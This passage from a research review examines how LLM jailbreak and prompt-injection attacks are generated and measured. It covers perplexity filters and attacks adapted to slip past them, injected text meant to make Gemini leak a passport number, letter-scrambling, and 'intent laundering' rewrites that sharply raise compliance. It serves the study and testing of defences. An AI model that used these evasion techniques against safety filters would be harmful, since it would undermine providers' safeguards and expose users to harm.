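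Hu and colleagues try to measure resemblance to users directly. They train GPT-2 on real users' prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and use the trained model as the reference. Their fidelity score is the perplexity of the real prompts divided by the perplexity of the generated ones, averaged over categories of harm. If the real prompts have a perplexity of 40 and the generated ones 80, fidelity is 0.5.

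This is a clear improvement on an untrained GPT-2, but a higher score does not always mean a closer resemblance to real prompts, although Hu and colleagues interpret it that way. Bland prompts with a perplexity of 20 would score 2, while prompts exactly as surprising as the real ones would score 1. The collection is also in English only, and most of the people who wrote the prompts were presumably not trying to jailbreak anything. A prompt could therefore score well by resembling an ordinary user's question and still be unlike anything an attacker would send.

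### The target as its own reference model

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the target model itself to measure how likely a prompt is. It builds on adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to find the failures that a system such as a self-driving car is most likely to run into, rather than any failure at all.

Their target is Llama-3.1 8B before any training as an assistant, so it simply continues whatever text it receives. The attacker is a second copy of the same model. It reads a harmless exchange from Reddit and adds some text, and the target continues from there. This goes on for up to three rounds. The attacker's reward for adding text a of n tokens to a conversation s is

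α · u(target's text) + ζ · u(both texts together) + γ · ln p_target(a | s) / n

Here u is Llama Guard's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be unsafe, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The last term is the negative log-perplexity of the attacker's text under the target model. Because the formula divides by n, a longer text doesn't automatically lose reward, whereas it does under the prior used by Lee and colleagues. During training the attacker writes two alternatives at each step, and a preference-learning algorithm makes the one with the higher reward more likely.

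Hardy and colleagues compared the trained attacker with four other sources of prompts. Each perplexity in the table is the exponential of the average log-perplexity they report.

| Source of prompts | Perplexity under the target | Target's replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the target | 21 | 2.6% |
| Copy fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 34 | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
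| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 72 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 83 | 5.7% |

According to the paper's summary, ASTPrompter has 5.1 times the success rate of earlier methods while using inputs that are 2.1 times as likely. No single method in the table fits both figures, so they appear to come from different comparisons. ASTPrompter's success rate is about five times that of the fine-tuned copy, but the copy's prompts were slightly more likely. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, but there ASTPrompter's success rate was nearly seven times as high.

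"2.1 times as likely" is a ratio of perplexities, so it applies to each token. For a text of 20 tokens, a factor of 2.1 per token makes the whole text about three million times as likely.

The human prompts are the strongest evidence here against equating likely text with human text. Their perplexity is more than three times that of the model's own text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people wrote these prompts for chatbots and not as replies to Reddit threads. But a rule that favored low perplexity under this target would still favor the model's text over the human prompts. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that fluency and likelihood "are not the same concept", and cite the higher perplexity of human prompts as an example.

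### Three reasons to want likely prompts

Hardy and colleagues argue that low-perplexity attacks are harder to filter, more likely to come up in harmless use, and more useful as training examples of what a model should avoid. All three are sensible reasons for the research, but they require different threat models.

If the concern is filters, the test should represent a deliberate attacker trying to get past one. This attacker needs a prompt whose perplexity, as measured by the filter's reference model, is below the filter's threshold. The target model's probabilities matter only if the filter uses the target as its reference model.

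Harmless use involves no attacker, but the model still produces something offensive or dangerous during an ordinary conversation. To find out how often this happens, a tester needs to know how often people write the words that lead up to it. The target's probabilities instead give the rate at which the target would write those words itself. That is the right rate to use when an untrained model continues a thread and produces toxic text. In a chat product, where a person writes half of the conversation, it could be very different from the rate at which people write those words.

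The argument that low-perplexity attacks are better for training doesn't depend on who sends the prompts. Hardy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned more effectively from low-perplexity text, and infer that low-perplexity attacks make the best negative examples. They then trained GPT-2 to avoid the kind of text their attacker writes, and report that its replies to attacks became 45% less unsafe on average. This suggests the attacks are useful for training. But the researchers didn't train another copy on high-perplexity attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether low perplexity helped. The relevant threat model is whatever attacks the model will face after training, and those could include gibberish.

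The distinction matters most when a search fails. If a developer runs ASTPrompter on a new model and finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that the model rarely drifts into unsafe text when left to continue on its own. It is weaker evidence that the model is safe with ordinary users, and weaker still that it is safe against an attacker with a $9 budget and a program that scrambles letters.

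### Scoring only the least likely tokens

A score based on the whole prompt can also reject text for reasons that have little to do with gibberish. Kwon and colleagues point out that a limit on total log-likelihood penalizes length and rare words such as proper names. Their alternative is the Min-K score, which is the fluency filter on the least likely tokens that found the most attacks in their experiments. It ignores most of the prompt and averages the log-probabilities of only the k least likely tokens:

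M_k(x) = (1/k) · Σ ln p_ref(xᵢ | earlier tokens), summed over the k least likely tokens

They set k to 7 and got the best balance between success and variety with a minimum score of around −10. This minimum requires the seven least likely tokens to have a typical probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The other tokens, which are all at least as likely, don't affect the score.

The script and the question from the length example show what this changes. Suppose one token in the question is a rare surname with a log-probability of −16, the other 14 tokens are equally likely, and the script's seven least likely tokens average −9. The table compares three rules on these prompts and on a version of the script that ends with 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a log-probability of −12.

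| Prompt | Total log-likelihood, minimum −150 | Perplexity, maximum 30 | Min-K with k = 7, minimum −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a rare surname | −59, passes | 50, fails | −4.9, passes |
| Persona script | −1,498, fails | 20, passes | −9, passes |
| Persona script with gibberish | −1,738, fails | 28, passes | about −12, fails |

Min-K accepts the question, which the perplexity filter rejects because of one unusual name, and the script, which the limit on total likelihood rejects for its length. It rejects the gibberish, which the perplexity filter accepts because 500 ordinary tokens dilute the 20 strange ones.

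The value of k determines how strange a prompt may be. At k = 1, the question would fail because of the surname alone. If k is very large, the average includes so many ordinary tokens that the filter hardly restricts anything. Kwon and colleagues found more distinct attacks as k rose to about 6, after which the number levelled off. Their printed examples fit this explanation. Prompts from the search with k = 7 tend to be longer and include rarer words, while a limit on total likelihood produced short prompts.

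Kwon and colleagues describe the Min-K score as robust to length, which is mostly right. Adding tokens to the end of a prompt cannot raise the score, and may lower it if one of the new tokens is among the seven least likely. A long script therefore has more chances to fail than a short question, but this disadvantage is tiny compared with a gap of more than 1,400 in total log-likelihood.

Min-K still measures how likely text is under a model. Requests with scrambled letters would probably fail, as would most ciphers, because they contain far more than seven unlikely tokens. Each turn of a conversation made of ordinary messages would pass.

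## Perplexity filters and the attacks they leave out

Jailbreak researchers began using perplexity filters in 2023 to protect models from gibberish. Some now also use them to decide which attacks are worth testing. This second use needs more evidence, because the tester has to know which systems have such a filter and what an attacker can get past it.

### A defence against gibberish

GCG's attack strings looked nothing like ordinary messages, and soon after the method appeared two teams tried to detect them by their perplexity. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The pair also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Those in proper English usually scored much lower than the attacks, but some scored ten times as high. Many of these high scorers were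 very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages.

A single threshold would therefore block too many ordinary users. GCG prompts tend to be long, since each one is a complete request with a suffix attached, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both length and perplexity. It flagged 355 of the 369 machine-made prompts in their test set (96.2%). Ten of the 14 it missed were left over from the start of the search, and they did not count these as attacks. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set.

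Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters. One measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high, so a long readable request can't dilute a short burst of gibberish. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. On five models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts got past the first filter and none past the second.

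They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. Their modified version of GCG looked for strings that minimise

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

where L_target is small when a compliant answer is probable, L_ppl is small when the text is fluent, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 0.1, the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and by then the attack worked about as often as the plain request. Shorter strings did better. With ten tokens instead of twenty, the attack succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. If those two events were independent, about one attempt in six would have managed both.

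Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter worked, but only "with currently available optimizers", and they warned that text optimisers might improve rapidly. The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% with the worst of the five models. The researchers called such losses untenable and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other checks rather than rejecting them on perplexity alone.

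Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget rather than restricting attackers to natural-looking text. Image-recognition researchers usually require an attack to be invisible to a human viewer, but nobody inspects the inputs to a language model in that way, so Jain and colleagues saw "little value in making attacks invisible."

### From a filter to a rule

Some later work kept the filter without the caveats. In a 2024 survey, Yi and colleagues argue that low-perplexity attacks deserve more attention because many defences reject high-perplexity prompts. *One Leak Away* (2025) counts prompts with a perplexity below 150 as linguistically natural, and calls naturalness desirable in practical attacks because irregular prompts may be easier to detect or filter.

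That threshold is much stricter than 997, the GPT-2 perplexity threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found best for a simple filter. If both thresholds used the same reference model, a prompt scoring 500 would be too unnatural for the research rule but would still pass the filter.

Boreiko and colleagues describe perplexity as "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy". The argument for testing only attacks that satisfy it seems to go like this:

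1. Deployed systems reject text that a language model finds unlikely.
2. Searches that optimise individual tokens cannot produce likely text and still succeed.
3. The strongest attacks that remain come from methods built to write fluently.

Conclusion: it is enough to test a model with fluent attacks.

Jain and colleagues' experiment supports premise 2, but only for one optimiser and a strict filter. Boreiko and colleagues tested the premise again with more kinds of search and a filter that ordinary users would hardly notice.

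### A filter made of counts

Their filter uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it and nothing else. In its simplest form, the probability of token b after token a is

p(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

If "prime" occurred a million times and "minister" followed it 200,000 times, the probability of "minister" after "prime" would be 0.2. A filter must also give a small probability to pairs that never occurred, because a single zero would make the perplexity infinite.

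A modern language model predicts text far better than counts of token pairs do, but Boreiko and colleagues object that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable and are hard to interpret. With counts, the same rule applies to every target model, and anyone can look up which token pairs made a prompt fail. Scoring a prompt also takes almost no compute.

The limit of 38,276 over any eight-token window is on a different scale from a threshold of 1,000 under GPT-2. A model that predicts each token from only the previous one gives text a higher perplexity, so the larger number does not by itself make the filter more lenient.

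Even so, the limit leaves an attacker plenty of room. The natural logarithm of 38,276 is about 10.55, so a window passes if the negative log-probabilities of its eight tokens add up to less than 84.4. If four tokens each have a probability of 1 in 100, together they use 18.4 of that total. This leaves 66 for the other four, so each of them can have a probability as low as 1 in 14 million. A prompt can therefore pass the filter even if no person would write it and no fluent attacker model would produce it.

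### Attacks adapted to the filter

Boreiko and colleagues ran their attacks on ten models with 300 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests. When they applied the filter to attacks designed without it, the success rate of the token-optimisation attacks fell to about zero. They report an average of 9% for GCG, but their figures for the individual models average about 1%. *LatentBreak* reports a similar pattern on 13 models, where a perplexity filter stopped nearly all suffix attacks but a fluent method still had substantial success.

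Then they adapted the searches to stay within the limit. PRS, the random token search that wraps each request in a fixed template, averaged 82% across the ten models, against 89% with no filter. GCG averaged 24%, against 28%. The constraint lowered these averages by seven and four percentage points, so premise 2 is false for this filter. A tester who had run only the original attacks would have concluded that the filter made the models almost immune to them.

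Adaptation worked here, though it had failed for Jain and colleagues, because the filter was much looser and the search was different. The older filter flagged roughly 9% of ordinary instructions, while the newer one is meant to reject 0.1% of ordinary text. Jain and colleagues also made GCG trade success against fluency at every step, whereas the newer search only had to stay below a perplexity limit and gained nothing from being more fluent than that limit required.

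Strictness accounts for some of the difference. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their filter until it accepted only 95% of ordinary text, PRS reached only about 25% on Llama2-7b, down from 63% under the original limit. A strict perplexity filter could therefore give a provider real protection, but it would also reject more ordinary messages. At 95% acceptance, it would turn away 50,000 in a million, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%.

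A filter can also use the target model's own perplexity, as Jain and colleagues' did. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter makes attacks require more computing without making the model more robust. The attacker has to run each candidate string through a large language model to check whether it passes, whereas the bigram filter needs only a few lookups. An attacker with a fixed amount of computing therefore tries fewer strings and succeeds less often, but the successful strings still exist and more computing would find them.

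Whether making attacks take more resources counts as robustness depends on the attacker. Filing cabinets for classified papers are rated only by how much time an attacker would need to get in, and Jain and colleagues say that a defence has value if it greatly raises the budget an attacker needs. Such a defence may well stop someone with one rented processor, but it would matter much less to a government. A success rate measured at a single budget doesn't show whether a filter removes attacks or makes them slower to find.

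### Whether fluent searches are the strongest

PAIR, which writes its attacks in ordinary sentences, had an average success rate of 13% under the same filter, lower than GCG and far lower than PRS at 82%. On Llama2-7b, adapted PRS reached 63% and PAIR 2%. A developer who tested that model only with PAIR would have missed almost all the attacks that get past the filter.

These figures don't establish that token searches are stronger in general. PRS succeeded partly because of a template that a person wrote in readable English. PAIR's attacker was Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 model, and a current model could probably write much better attacks. GCG also lost to fluent methods on some of the ten targets. The experiment shows that fluent methods don't always find the strongest attacks under a perplexity limit, but the ranking could differ on another target.

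The results were different on a newer model from Google. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested whether text planted in material Gemini reads could make it pass on the user's passport number. This is prompt injection, not a jailbreak, but the searches are closely related. TAP and Actor Critic write the planted text in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds a suffix of random tokens. The table gives success rates for an email task and a calendar task, with no external defence.

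| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (sentences) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (sentences) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Random tokens worked about as well as sentences against Gemini 2.0 but hardly worked at all against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had trained the newer model on attacks derived from all three searches, and the training evidently helped much more against random tokens. No perplexity filter was involved, so the training is what justifies concentrating on fluent attacks when testing Gemini 2.5. The team had to run the token search as well to learn this.

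Fluent attacks also vary greatly. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) sent 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, to six models that people can run on their own computers. Four of the models refused all 100. When the attacks spread a harmful goal over four messages, the same four models failed in 5% to 75.7% of conversations, even with a monitor running. DeepSeek-r1 had the highest failure rate, but a test that used only single messages would have given it a perfect score, however fluent the messages were.

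### Languages on the wrong side of the filter

A filter that accepts 99.9% of ordinary text can still reject most of what some people write. Boreiko and colleagues ran the 300 HarmBench requests through their filter in several languages, without adding any attack.

| Language | Requests rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 of 300 | 0.3% |
| German | 87 of 300 | 29% |
| Finnish | 206 of 300 | 68.7% |
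| Chinese | 0 of 300 | 0% |

Finnish speakers presumably do badly because the text behind the counts contains little Finnish. Familiarity can't be the only factor, though, because then Chinese would hardly do better than English. The difference is probably due to how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, breaks up Chinese characters. If it splits them into small fragments that often occur together, each pair of fragments looks common even when the sentence is unusual.

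This filter would be useless as a defence for a company with customers in Finland. When researchers use it to choose which attacks to test, they exclude most attacks written in Finnish and none written in Chinese, without anyone having decided that this is a sensible assumption about attackers.

The excluded attackers may matter. Shi and colleagues translated TAP's planted texts from English into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. About three quarters became less effective, but some that had worked poorly in English became more effective, especially in Chinese.

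Subject matter causes the same problem as language. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. A tester who applied a strict perplexity rule to a coding assistant could exclude many of its users' everyday messages.

### What current systems use

The argument also depends on deployed systems rejecting unlikely text, and there is little public evidence that they do. Companies rarely publish details of their filters. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends perplexity checks for production use, which shows that some developers have been advised to install them but not how many did.

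Overviews from 2025 give perplexity a smaller place. *Broken-Token* (2025) calls it the classical approach and lists it alongside systems that use a language model to judge what a prompt means, such as Llama Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Another toolkit, LLM-Guard, screens for gibberish with a trained classifier instead of perplexity. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used that scanner alongside its own perplexity filter, which could be tested only on Llama-3-8B because it needed the model's internal probabilities.

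A company that runs its own model already has those probabilities, and an outside developer could use GPT-2 as the reference model, so lack of access is more an inconvenience than a barrier. False alarms are probably a better reason to avoid perplexity filters, although researchers continue to refine the filters. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, for example, describes a method that looks for individual suspicious tokens instead of judging the whole prompt.

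Some indirect evidence also suggests that leading services did not have strict filters. In 2024, the program that scrambled letters and capitals in harmful requests got GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with most of those requests. A strict perplexity filter in front of those models should have blocked many of the scrambled versions. Shi and colleagues later tried a similar method on Gemini 2.0, randomly dropping vowels and changing capitals in a weak planted instruction. After 100 steps, the instruction's success rate on fresh examples had risen from 4% to 32%. They tested the core model without the guardrails that surround it in Google's products, so this result doesn't show whether those guardrails would have caught the garbled text.

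Someone who downloads a model may face no filter. Pratap and colleagues point out that models run locally through the popular program Ollama lack the moderation that commercial services provide. Whoever sets up the model has to add any defence.

Pratap and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter. It flagged none of their 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence than the number of records suggests, because the same 100 prompts appear once for each combination of six models and five thresholds. They also studied fluent jailbreaks, which they define partly by their ordinary perplexity, so the filter had little chance of catching them. The result still agrees with the 23 misses out of 23 that Alon and Kamfonas reported three years earlier. Perplexity filters catch almost none of the readable jailbreaks that people share.

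The Gemini tests offer the most direct comparison between a perplexity filter and language models used as classifiers. Shi and colleagues set the filter to flag 1% of harmless text. They also prompted separate language models to detect attacks, without training them to do so. One classifier read the planted text and Gemini's response, and the other read only the user's request and the response. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of an attack designed without the defence, followed by the rate after the attacker adapted to it.

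| Defence on Gemini 2.0 | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99.8%, 62.4% | 65.4%, 75.0% | 97.8%, 68.0% |
| Classifier that reads the planted text | 37.6%, 10.8% | 68.2%, 5.0% | 0.4%, 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads only the user's request and the response | 0.4%, 3.0% | 0.2%, 0% | 0.4%, 0.4% |

The perplexity filter did surprisingly badly against unadapted Beam Search, which produces the kind of gibberish the filter should catch. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a similar filter had detected 75% of Beam Search's planted texts. One likely reason is that the table reports only the best text each search found. If a filter has a 75% chance of catching each text, independently of the others, an attacker with ten texts has a 94% chance of getting at least one past it.

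Several adapted attacks succeeded less often than the originals. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model gives the search a poorer signal, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk.

The classifier that is not given the planted text was by far the best defence, but it would not work against jailbreaks. It compares what the user asked for with what Gemini did. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so a harmful response matches the request.

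The classifier that reads the planted text is more like the tools that screen for jailbreaks. Against it, Beam Search was the weakest of the three searches before adaptation, at 0.4%, and the strongest afterwards, at 14.8%. TAP came close, at 10.8%, with about a twentieth of the queries, so an attacker limited to few queries might still prefer a search that writes sentences. But a tester who had dropped token searches after seeing the 0.4% would have missed the most successful adapted attack on that classifier.

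## Seed prompts and instructions that set where a search begins

A search that starts too far from a prompt may never find it, even if the prompt would pass every filter. Some searches start from a pool of seed prompts. Others start from written instructions to an attacker model, which guide its first attempts.

### How a search grows from its seeds

*Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RTPE, a search that turns 12 attack prompts into 4,800, mostly through a loop of four steps.

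1. Select: the program takes one prompt from the pool that worked well and one that worked badly.
2. Rewrite: an attacker model reads both, along with a passage of poetry, and writes a new prompt on a given topic, such as fraud.
3. Test: the target answers the new prompt, and a judge scores the answer from 0 to 10 for how unsafe it is.
4. Keep: the new prompt joins the pool with its score, and the loop starts again.

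RTPE keeps its failed attempts as examples of what to avoid, while many searches discard them. Its search loop produces 1,920 prompts. A second stage makes 2,880 variants of some of these by narrowing the topic, reordering the words, shortening the text or turning it into a dialogue.

Every prompt in such a search descends from a seed, so a prompt that differs from all the seeds in several ways can be very hard to reach. For example, suppose a prompt that would break the target differs from the nearest seed in five respects, such as its topic, its language and the role it gives the model. Each rewrite makes one change, picked at random from 100 possible changes that include the five needed. Without feedback on whether it is getting closer, the program has about a 1 in 83 million chance of making all five changes in five rewrites.

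Now suppose the judge's score rises with every right change, and the program discards all other rewrites. The search then needs 100/5 + 100/4 + 100/3 + 100/2 + 100/1 rewrites on average, or about 228. It can find the target prompt in an afternoon, even though that prompt is as far from the seed as before.

Jailbreak searches often get little feedback on partial progress. A target may refuse every halfway version in the same words, and a judge that records only success or failure scores them all zero. Real attacker models can make several changes at once, which helps, but they mostly make changes that are common in their training text. Prompts that combine several unusual features therefore remain hard to reach from ordinary seeds.

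Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of seeds mattered by running RTPE against GPT-3.5 with three different seed sets. The prompts succeeded 80%, 73% and 75% of the time. Some rival methods varied more. One that replaces its oldest examples ranged from 38% to 57%, and one that replaces its newest ranged from 22% to 36%.

RTPE seems fairly robust to the choice of seeds, but all three seed sets were drawn at random from a single collection of attack prompts, so the comparison doesn't test seeds from a different community or in a different style. In the investigator experiments by Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, the two starting collections came from quite different sources, and the choice between them mattered a great deal on models that had given the search no feedback.

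The passage of poetry mattered more than the seeds. Replacing it with passages from novels lowered the success rate from 80% to 54%, and replacing it with news articles lowered the rate to 70%. A reader would need to know about the poems as well as the 12 prompts to understand what attacker RTPE represents.

### What is asked and how it is asked

Some seeds determine what the attacker asks for, such as a phishing email or a bomb recipe, while others, such as jailbreak templates, writing styles and personas, determine how the attacker asks. A search can have plenty of variety in one and almost none in the other. GPTFuzzer, for example, evolves its templates but inserts the same list of harmful requests into them. It could find a new way of asking and still not reveal that the target will help with a crime that isn't on the list.

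In most tests, the judge marks a rewrite as a failure if it drifts from the original request to some other harm, even when the target gives a dangerous answer.

The list is usually AdvBench, which has 520 requests, or HarmBench, whose standard set has 200. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers cite these two or the main collections that build on them. StrongREJECT, another well-known collection, takes 25 of its 313 requests directly from AdvBench. Any peculiarity in AdvBench therefore affects a large share of the published success rates.

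Many of AdvBench's requests nearly duplicate one another. Golchin and Wetter used a small language model to convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored every pair by cosine similarity, on which identical texts score 1. Over 45% of the requests had at least one near-identical partner, with a similarity of 0.95 or more, and over 11% had a partner at 0.99.

For comparison, they ran the same check on an equal number of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, at 16%, compared with 3.5% for its own mathematics sample.

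Comparing AdvBench with mathematics problems favors AdvBench in one way, as the researchers point out, because nobody expects mathematics problems to be especially varied. But it also puts AdvBench at a disadvantage, because mathematics problems are longer than one-line requests and contain many names and numbers that set them apart. Still, HarmBench's requests are mostly short too, and far fewer of them are duplicates, so brevity can't be the main reason for AdvBench's repetition.

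When Golchin and Wetter merged requests with a similarity above 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207, while HarmBench kept all 200. An ordinary success rate still counts the other 313 AdvBench requests. Suppose a model complies with 21 of the 207 distinct requests, and none of those 21 has a near-copy. Its attack success rate is 10% on the shorter list but 4% on the full one. If it instead complied with a request that had many near-copies, it would look worse on the full list. Either way, each request's weight in the score depends on how somebody compiled the list, and nobody chose those weights to match what attackers want.

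### Requests that announce their own intent

AdvBench and HarmBench also state their requests bluntly. The most common phrases in the two lists include "commit identity theft", "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter suspected that models were refusing because of such phrases and might not recognise the same aims in milder language. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, remove the overtly alarming wording from every request while keeping the request's purpose. They then sent both versions to ten models.

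On AdvBench, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% for the rewritten ones. HarmBench's average was 10.55% before the rewriting and 79.10% after it. The researchers had not used StrongREJECT when designing their method, but its average rose about as much as AdvBench's, to 88.06% from 3.54%. These figures are for one rewrite per request. With up to four more attempts at the requests that had failed, every model's ASR reached at least 90%.

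The rewriting also changed which models looked safest. The table shows six of the ten models on HarmBench.

| Model | ASR, original requests | ASR, rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 89.0% |

Of the ten models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest attack success rates on the original requests and the highest on the more tactful rewrites. A buyer who compared the models using only the published list would have picked the two most vulnerable to the rewrites.

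Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words cause most refusals. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because rewriting the requests changed their setting as well as their vocabulary, and they report no separate test of each. Any effective jailbreak would also have produced a large rise in compliance. A cleaner test would be to put the alarming words back into the rewritten requests and check whether the refusals return.

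It is also uncertain whether the rewritten requests still ask for the same real harm. A response to a rewritten request counted only if the judge found it both unsafe and practical in the real world, whereas a response to an original request only had to be unsafe. But the judge was GPT-5.1, which had also rewritten the requests, so the same model decided whether the result served the original purpose. On average, it rated at least 98% of the unsafe responses as practical in every round on every collection, so the added requirement hardly affected the results.

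Three human experts checked 100 of the responses. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on practicality 94% of the time, but pairs of experts agreed with each other only 77% of the time. When most verdicts are the same, a judge can also reach high agreement by nearly always giving the common answer.

The answer may well differ between kinds of harm. The two responses that Golchin and Wetter discuss in detail concern a disinformation campaign and a trade in stolen cars. General advice about organising people probably holds up better than a chemical recipe when the setting changes, because one wrong quantity can ruin the recipe. Their tables give success rates by model, so a reader can't tell how much of the 79.10% comes from requests where precision matters.

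The paper's claims about real attackers have the least support. It says that even minimally capable attackers rarely use such overt language, and cites general works on computer security and deception, but it includes no count of what attackers write to chatbots. Researchers could study this using existing collections of real jailbreak prompts. If some attackers ask bluntly, 3.86% is a fair estimate of their success on a single try. AdvBench is useful to a developer for assessing those attackers, but it provides very little information about anyone who thinks even briefly about how to phrase the request.

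### Instructions as a starting point

Many searches begin with instructions to an attacker model or a human tester rather than with a seed pool. Researchers usually compare attack methods and treat the instructions as background. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead kept the method fixed and changed the instructions.

An initial review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, identified 13 dimensions along which the instructions differ. Some are properties of the text, such as its length, how narrowly it specifies the risk, and whether it includes examples or defines harm. Others concern the exercise itself, such as who takes part, how long they have and what they earn. Participants in one exercise received little more than an instruction to make the AI behave badly, while those in others received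 a taxonomy of risks with criteria for each category.

The review also found that people and attacker models tend to get different instructions. Instructions for an attacker model typically assign it a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and often tell it that no ethical limits apply. Instructions for people usually begin with an objective and frequently list things they must not do. Manual and automated tests of the same model may therefore represent different attackers, partly because the human testers had rules to follow.

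For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They adapted each to three areas of risk (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that area, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest focused on instructions for making the poison ricin.

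This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and improved them with PAIR, which rewrites prompts based on the target's replies. Sending the results to five target models produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable data. The success rates below are shares of those attacks.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity: broad, middle, narrow | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
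| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: absent, present | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Definitions of harm: absent, present | 18.7%, 15.1% |

All four differences were statistically significant, though modest compared with the jump in *Intent Laundering*. The first drafts had failed when the researchers sent them directly to the targets, so the attacks' success depended heavily on PAIR's rewriting, but the starting instructions still affected the results after that rewriting.

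The average for specificity combines opposite patterns across types of harm. Narrower instructions lowered success for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%, and for harm to autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, success was lowest at the middle level, at 16.0%, and highest at the narrowest, at 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, success for physical harm dropped from 13.9% with the broad instructions to 5.3% with the narrow ones.

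That drop may be due more to what counts as success than to how well the attacker searched. An attacker with a broad brief can succeed by eliciting something mildly dangerous, while one told to focus on ricin probably has to get past the target's strictest safeguards. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate combines harms of different severity. A reader needs both rates to see that the model resisted the worst request fairly well (5.3%) but failed more often when lesser harms also counted (13.9%).

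The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers did not add or remove them, but compared five original texts that already had or lacked them. Five texts are too few to separate the effect of examples from that of anything else the texts with examples share. Length has a similar problem, and its ranking is also unstable. Long instructions have the highest raw success rate, but short ones do better once the statistical model adjusts for the other properties.

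Feffer and colleagues compared the effects of instructions and target models by estimating how much the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) typically vary with each. A typical shift between target models multiplies the odds by about 1.31, and a typical shift between areas of risk by about 1.24. These shifts would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively, so the choice of which area of risk to test mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

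The five targets all have downloadable weights, and three come from the same company, Mistral. A wider range of models would probably have produced larger differences between targets and made the instructions look less important. The researchers did repeat the experiment with an unnamed proprietary frontier model. Success rates rose across the board when it was the attacker and fell when it was the target, but the main patterns across instructions held in both roles, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one small attacker model. Feffer and colleagues argue that reports should disclose their instructions, since a low success rate reflects the instructions as well as the model.

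### Personas and whom they represent

Some instructions assign the attacker model a persona. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that automated red teaming adds categories of risk and styles of attack without considering "who the adversarial prompts are meant to represent". Their method adds a persona to RainbowPlus, an evolutionary search that rewrites seed prompts by combining a category of harm with a style such as misspelling.

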